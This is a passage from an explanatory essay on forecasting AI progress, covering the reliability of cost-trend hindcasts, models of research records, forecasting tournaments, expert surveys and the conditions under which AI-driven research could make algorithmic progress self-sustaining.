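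The sample also depended on which data were available. Nearly three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical records come from a book that a consulting firm published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of raw materials. Longer records allow more forecasts, so American milk production alone accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391. Farmer and Lafond found the same overall pattern when they weighted technologies equally and when they removed half of them at random. These checks show that the pattern doesn't depend on a few odd records, but they don't rule out a bias that affects the whole collection. Lafond and colleagues, who took most of their data from published experience curves, say their own sample probably has a strong bias of this kind.

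Because of how these technologies were selected, real forecasts would probably be too optimistic more often than these hindcasts were. Even in this sample, progress tended to be slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though fewer technologies could be tested that far out. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a test on six energy technologies in which time trends, experience curves and experts all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Adding a fixed allowance for optimism would have made those forecasts worse. The review also reports that the number of transistors on processors from 2014 to 2018 stayed within the error bars of forecasts based on data since 1970.

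### Carrying the method over to algorithms

None of the algorithms in the earlier sections has a long record of yearly prices like milk's. The estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient covers 11 years and comes from a model fitted to many systems. Farmer and Lafond's method can still give a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, with as much noise as their data would suggest for something improving that fast, the central forecast for the next five years is about a 100-fold gain. The range within one standard deviation is 8-fold to 1,200-fold. Many published forecasts of algorithmic progress show much less uncertainty.

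The drift may also reflect the choice of baseline more than a change in the technology, since a modern network's measured rate of progress depends on whether it is compared with LSTMs or early Transformers. Solar power doesn't have this problem because a watt is the same product every year.

For a well-defined problem, such as the earlier one with a 27 per cent chance of a millionfold gain over 20 years, the record may contain no improvement. If there had been none in the past 20 years, a forecaster would estimate both the drift and the noise at zero. The formula would then give an error of zero for the next 20 years, even though the chance of an enormous gain would be the same as before. Estimating that chance requires data from other problems, because this problem's record doesn't contain such a gain.

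### Jumps and refinements

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied when new records occur across 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas. The data include 385 AI tasks, the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, programming contests and Formula 1 lap speeds. They tracked progress by the number of attempts instead of by year, and marked each attempt that beat every earlier one on the same task.

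In all nine areas, records came in bursts separated by long gaps. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it usually took to get the next one. The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than it would have if people had tried unrelated ideas at random.

Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which a solution has many components, each with a score. Some attempts replace every component at random. The rest refine the best solution so far by trying random replacements for a single component until they find a better one. The search then moves to the next component, where an improvement is often easy to find, so one record tends to lead quickly to others.

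Under the model, a long period without progress during refinement is a reason to expect a longer wait, rather than a sign that a breakthrough is due. Suppose people have tried 100 replacements for a component since the last record. If they try another 100, the best of all 200 is equally likely to be in either half, so there is a 50 per cent chance that the second 100 will include a new record. There is a 10 per cent chance that the next record will take more than 900 further attempts.

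Over many attempts, the model predicts that the number of records grows roughly in proportion to n ÷ ln n, where n is the number of attempts. Increasing the attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 gives about 7.5 times as many records. If every attempt had the same chance of success, there would be 10 times as many, while unrelated random ideas would give only about 1.3 times as many. Because the forecast depends on the number of attempts, it can account for changes in research effort, unlike a time trend. If the number of people working on a task falls by half, records should arrive at nearly half the old yearly rate.

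It is harder to forecast a single task over a long period. In Yin and Wang's data, fast progress tends to lead to more fast progress, so early luck does not average out as it would if records occurred independently, and tasks in the same area can end up with very different numbers of records. In the model, going from 1,000 attempts to a million reduces the spread between tasks, as a proportion of the average, by less than a third, whereas with independent records it would shrink more than 20-fold. Progress is therefore fairly predictable in the short run, when a forecaster can see whether a task is in a burst of fast progress, but much less so in the long run.

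This is consistent with the better track record of cost trends. The price of a transistor reflects many improvements in materials, machines and designs, so a delay in one may coincide with a burst in another. A single AI task has fewer sources of progress. Yin and Wang also count records without measuring their size, so a tiny improvement in accuracy counts as much as the first Transformer. Their results can help a forecaster judge when the next record is likely, but not how much compute it will save.

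### A forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict some of these quantities directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. About 30 superforecasters answered each computing question.

For hardware, the superforecasters predicted the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, converted their median forecast for 2024 to 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar. Cotra's updated forecast for 2025 was about five times higher, at 3.8 × 10^18. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure was already above both forecasts and outside the superforecasters' 90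 per cent range.

Part of this gap arose because the superforecasters had to predict retail prices at launch, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less. Some participants also started from outdated data and unknowingly predicted that the lowest price in 2024 would be higher than the price when they made their forecasts. Even a perfect forecast of the growth rate would have given the wrong answer from that starting point.

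Their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price of computing halves every 4.1 years, so computing per dollar grows by about 18 per cent a year. That is similar to the slow trend AI Impacts found around 2017, and far below the 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI later measured for AI chips between 2023 and 2025. The faster recent trend has been the better guide so far, but the measures differ, and the forecast runs to 2050, so it could still prove right if progress slows.

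For the algorithm question, forecasters estimated how much less compute would be needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at labelling photographs by the end of 2024 and 2030. The superforecasters' median answers imply that the compute needed halves every 19 months. In the companion article *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) compared their range of growth rates, about 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year, with the roughly 2.5-fold a year that Erdil and Besiroglu had estimated from past vision models. The superforecasters look very pessimistic beside that figure, but it was published two months after the tournament closed. The trend available to them was OpenAI's 16-month halving time, close to their forecast.

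This comparison sets a forecast against an estimate of past progress, whereas the hardware comparison used an actual outcome. Erdil and Besiroglu's 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it includes the superforecasters' figure of 19 months. The superforecasters' range is also narrower than it should be, because Hadshar calculated its ends by pairing a low forecast for 2024 with a low one for 2030, and a high one with a high one. Allowing for a low value in 2024 and a high one in 2030 would make the range of growth rates much wider.

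The answer to the tournament question also depended on whether anyone would keep trying to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less compute. One team noticed that OpenAI's public page for new efficiency records had received no submissions, and suggested that researchers had lost interest. If so, the official record could stay the same for years while training methods for other tasks continued to improve.

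## How experts and forecasting models treat the dependence

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. The five inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger and more accessible training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

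Respondents expected the largest loss from a smaller fall in the cost of computing, and the smallest losses from halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress. They thought all five inputs mattered a good deal. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. Individual estimates varied widely for every input.

Far more respondents than expected answered 0 per cent (no effect) or 100 per cent (all progress lost), so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. An answer of 0 per cent is defensible if other inputs would have made up for the loss, but it is hard to see how halving any one input could have wiped out ten years of progress. The 15 per cent response rate is probably a smaller problem, since Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of the paper that most groups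 of researchers responded at similar rates.

### What half of an input means

The survey's wording makes the ranking hard to interpret because respondents had to imagine a much larger change for computing than for researcher effort. They imagined that computing costs had fallen about half as far on a logarithmic scale, so a 100-fold fall would become a 10-fold one, but only that there had been half as much researcher effort.

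Suppose the return to research is 1 and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a gain of 59,000-fold, or almost 16 doublings. According to the growth equation, halving research effort in each of those years would have reduced the gain to about 30,000-fold, a loss of one doubling. Halving the improvement in efficiency on a logarithmic scale would instead have reduced the gain to 243-fold, a loss of eight doublings. Respondents may have ranked computing first partly because the question specified a larger cut to it.

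Two people with identical beliefs could also give different answers if they measure progress differently. Losing one of 16 doublings reduces progress by 6 per cent on a logarithmic scale, but it leaves final efficiency 50 per cent lower.

The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for researchers, chips and data, and researchers produce algorithms. A respondent who imagines funding cut by half must decide whether the number of researchers also halves. If it does, her answers about funding and researcher effort count some of the same loss twice. If it doesn't, she must imagine the same number of people working with far less equipment or pay. The five estimates therefore can't be added up or read as shares of progress.

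Grace and colleagues did not ask directly whether these inputs are endogenous, for example whether the price of computing would have fallen more slowly if fewer people had worked on AI. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its introduction to the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, mentions questions about when AI will reach human-level abilities, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences may be, but none about halved inputs or the links between them.

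In the closest question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents judged the argument that, if AI systems came to do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI changed greatly over that period. Researchers who accept the argument must believe that AI progress depends on research effort, but those who reject it may believe this too and expect something else, such as a shortage of chips, to limit the speed.

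### Three kinds of model

Anyone who builds a forecasting model has to specify how hardware, spending and algorithms affect one another. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gives each its own curve and assumes that none affects the others. Cotra therefore didn't have to explain what causes each trend, and anyone can check a curve against data and replace it. But a user who lowers the spending curve to represent a recession will get the same hardware and algorithm forecasts as before.

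Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models progress in hardware and algorithms as the result of research that investors pay for. It uses a version of the growth equation to convert that research into progress, with diminishing returns. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, investment becomes more profitable and rises. A recession in this model would slow spending and, after a delay, progress in hardware and algorithms.

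An endogenous model requires more assumptions than one like Cotra's. Davidson had to choose separate returns to research for hardware and software, a rule for how investors respond to better AI, and an elasticity of substitution that determines how much the remaining human tasks limit the gains from automating the others. All of these are uncertain, and some have little data behind them. An endogenous model would not necessarily have predicted the early 2020s better than Cotra's did, because someone using it in 2020 would still have had to predict how eagerly companies would spend.

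Davidson's model also belongs to a third kind, in which AI does part of the research. He gave roughly even odds that it would take less than three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Unlike models that use separate curves or assume that only people do research, models of this kind can represent progress that speeds itself up. They need one more assumption, about how much research a more capable AI adds, and their results depend heavily on it.

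In this simplified example, algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, the return to research is 1 (with λ and β both 0.4), and spending on staff and computing then stops growing. The feedback in the last three rows is the percentage by which AI raises research effort when algorithmic efficiency improves by 1 per cent.

| Assumption | Gain in algorithmic efficiency over the next five years |
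|---|---|
| Algorithms follow a separate trend | 243-fold |
| Progress depends on research, with no AI feedback | 18-fold |
| AI feedback of 0.6 | About 50-fold |
| AI feedback of 1 | 243-fold |
| AI feedback of 1.5 | Infinite after about four and a half years |

Extending the old trend through a spending freeze gives the same answer as assuming that AI exactly makes up for the missing growth in research effort. A forecaster may have good reasons to believe this, but should recognize it as an assumption. The equation no longer describes anything real when it gives an infinite result, because algorithms would reach some limit first. Still, the difference between the 18-fold and infinite results comes from a single number that nobody has measured well.

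### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out what that number would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of researchers, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. In their basic model this happens when the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

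The product gives the size of the further improvement in algorithms that follows from an initial 1 per cent improvement. Suppose researchers improve algorithms by 1 per cent, which makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable on some scale. If each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to research effort, effort rises by 0.6 per cent. With a return to research of 1.5, that improves algorithms by a further 0.9 per cent. The second improvement is smaller than the first, so progress eventually slows unless people or chips are added. If each 1 per cent of capability added 0.4 per cent to effort instead, the second improvement would be 1.2 per cent and progress would accelerate.

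Even with AI doing all the research, progress could slow down if the remaining ideas became difficult fast enough or the experiments needed more chips than anyone had. This implies that the statistician I. J. Good was too confident when he argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion.

The elasticities can also change. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training involves two processes and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. If each process uses 50 units of compute and AI makes that one ten times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement saves only 4.5 more. AI progress could therefore speed up for a while and then return to its old pace, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

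Another distinction is between narrow and broad abilities. AI might become very good at making training cheaper, because a computer can check within hours whether a change worked, without becoming equally good at running a business or designing a clinical trial. Algorithmic efficiency could then improve faster with little effect on the economy. Forecasts of training costs and forecasts of economic growth would therefore need different versions of the condition.

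### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into this index by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. In its data, models trained with about ten times as much compute score 15 points higher, so one point corresponds to roughly 15 per cent more compute.

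If better algorithms can replace extra compute, one point also corresponds to algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent more efficient. With a return to research of 1, producing that improvement takes 15 per cent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive to meet this condition.

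They roughly estimated the actual effect by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. On this estimate, AI progress was not yet self-sustaining.

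The fourfold figure comes from a survey in which employees estimated their own productivity. Anthropic reported it in the system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. It also describes a different model from Opus 4.8, whose score they use.

Research also needs computing, so a gain in engineers' productivity raises research effort by less than the gain itself. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as in the estimates given earlier, a fourfold gain in productivity raises effort by a factor of only about 1.6. The table spreads three reported gains over the same 16 points and shows the effect of this adjustment. It does not account for differences in dates and models, so the rows show only a rough range.

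| Reported gain | Size | Gain per index point | If staff are a third of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates in early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | 2–4% | About 1% |
| Anthropic employees' own estimates | 4-fold | 9% | 3% |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8-fold | 13% | 4% |

All of these estimates are below the 15 per cent threshold, which supports the conclusion, but the threshold is uncertain too. The return to research could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1 on the estimates of efficiency growth discussed earlier, which would put the threshold anywhere from 19 down to 7 per cent. With a return of 2.1, the 9 per cent estimate would exceed the threshold.

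An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent effect would be about 17 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

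A second way to estimate the effect gives more reason for scepticism. Suppose a company can get more from its AI researchers either by making them more capable or by running more of them. Older research on this trade-off implies that a gain of one index point is worth the same as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The effect of one point on total research effort is then that percentage multiplied by AI's share of research spending. For the effect to reach the 15 per cent threshold, companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI researchers. But the 15 to 30 per cent range comes from combining two studies, published by 2023, of different tasks and different generations of models.

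Both methods assume that algorithms and compute are interchangeable. If many algorithmic gains appear only when models grow, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms would raise capability less when compute is fixed, and the threshold would be higher. The calibration also leaves out the revenue and investment that more capable AI brings in, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues set this economic loop aside because it is slower, but companies already use revenue from AI to buy computing. In a fuller model, the economic loop could push the total above 1 even if the research loop were too weak on its own.

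### What the laboratories measure

AI companies began publishing more figures on AI's role in their own research in 2026, partly because they wanted to know how close they were to automating it. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of these figures, but few correspond to a term in the condition.

Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day had risen roughly eightfold since 2024. This is a real change in how engineers work, but lines of code are an input to research. AI may also write longer programs than a person would, so a result that took 100 lines in 2024 might take 300 now.

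Another Anthropic test compared the judgement of AI and human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision in 64 per cent of cases, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. Choosing the next step in a project is closer to what limits research than writing code is. But making the better choice 64 per cent of the time does not necessarily save 64 per cent of the work, and someone still has to recognise the cases in which the human was right.

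OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Such fast growth suggests that the company finds the AI useful, but the effect on research depends on the starting share. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would leave AI a minor input, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would mean that half of the company's research computing now goes on AI that writes code.

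The companies' tests of autonomous research have mixed results. On problems with a clear score, such as making a program faster, recent models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours to work on them. The models still solve few of the harder debugging problems. The tests are also tidier than real research, where nobody has written down the problem or how to score a solution.

Self-reports are the least reliable of these measures. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. That error is a reason to distrust surveys in which engineers estimate their own speed. The 19 per cent figure is a poor guide to the tools' effect in 2026, because they have improved a great deal since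 the trial.

An AI company could measure the missing elasticity more directly. When it has a new model, it could randomly assign some research teams to keep using the old one for a few weeks, then compare how much each group improves its training methods. The difference between the groups, divided by the gap between the models' index scores, would give the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such a trial, and for figures on how companies split their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI.

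METR has published a smaller test of how much progress more AI research would bring. Researchers had AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply but almost stopped making progress after using a few thousand dollars of computing. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. If this is typical, running ten times as many agents would help research much less than the early gains suggest. The agents' results come from a single run on one small program, so a better system or a less thoroughly explored problem could produce different results.

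### What researchers expect

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had replaced each person with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing for experiments kept growing at its recent pace. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster.

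Those guesses imply that progress responds only weakly to labour. If progress scales as a power of labour, a twofold speed-up from 900 times as much labour corresponds to an exponent of 0.1, and a 20-fold speed-up to 0.44. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate for human ability in computer vision, about 0.29, lies between the two and would give a sevenfold speed-up. This agreement shouldn't carry much weight, because nobody has observed a 900-fold increase in research labour, and a power law that fits small differences between teams may fail long before that.

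Most of the five interviewees thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, but they disagreed about how far AI could get around it. Some expected large gains from stopping unpromising experiments early, avoiding subtle mistakes and choosing better questions. One thought that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could be. The interviewers found all five through their own professional contacts and say the sample probably represents people who expect fast progress.

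*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI first helps programmers, then takes over parts of projects, and finally completes whole cycles of research.

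They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Eleven mentioned limited computing as a constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, often expecting AI to find ideas harder. Two said judging ideas would be the hard part, since AI can already produce plenty. A doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that experts with decades of experience often can't tell which is which. The student added that models learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

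If AI can run experiments but people still have to choose them, a more capable AI will help less once the queue of experiments is longer than people can manage. A company's feedback loop could therefore be strong for a year or two and then weaken.

Most current employees of the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers may be better informed, since they had used systems that nobody outside had seen, and some had watched sceptical predictions fail one after another. But they may also be biased, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need investors to believe in it too. Academics may be biased towards scepticism, since they told Field and colleagues that their profession rewards criticism and that taking such scenarios seriously could damage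 a career.

The interviews are better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. One researcher developed the categories alone, and the team used an AI model to sort the participants' positions for the charts.

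### How likely is a large acceleration?

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic gains) would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast. The median estimate was 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters.

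Suppose compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. For total progress to become three times as fast while compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would need to be about five and a half times as fast, with efficiency improving more than 400-fold a year. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely. They expected the fastest gains from improvements made after a model's initial training.

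Participants also estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. This condition raised the superforecasters' median from 8 to 18 per cent and the experts' from 20 to 20.5 per cent, so most participants still thought the acceleration unlikely. AI success on tasks that take a person a day would hardly change their forecasts, because many already expected it by 2027.

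The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more doubtful even then. They disagree about what would follow from automation, and better tests of AI might not settle that.

With 18 participants, one changed answer could noticeably move a median, and on several questions estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive and found signs that participants had understood the main definition in different ways. The participants answered before most of the laboratory figures for 2026 existed. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. His forecast is compatible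 with METR's medians, because a system could build its successor without improving AI three times faster than people had.

Money and electricity are further reasons for doubt. Epoch AI found that training costs grew 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $1.8 trillion six years later. Growth in spending must slow before then unless AI has made the economy much larger. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Neither limit would matter much if algorithms could improve quickly without more chips.
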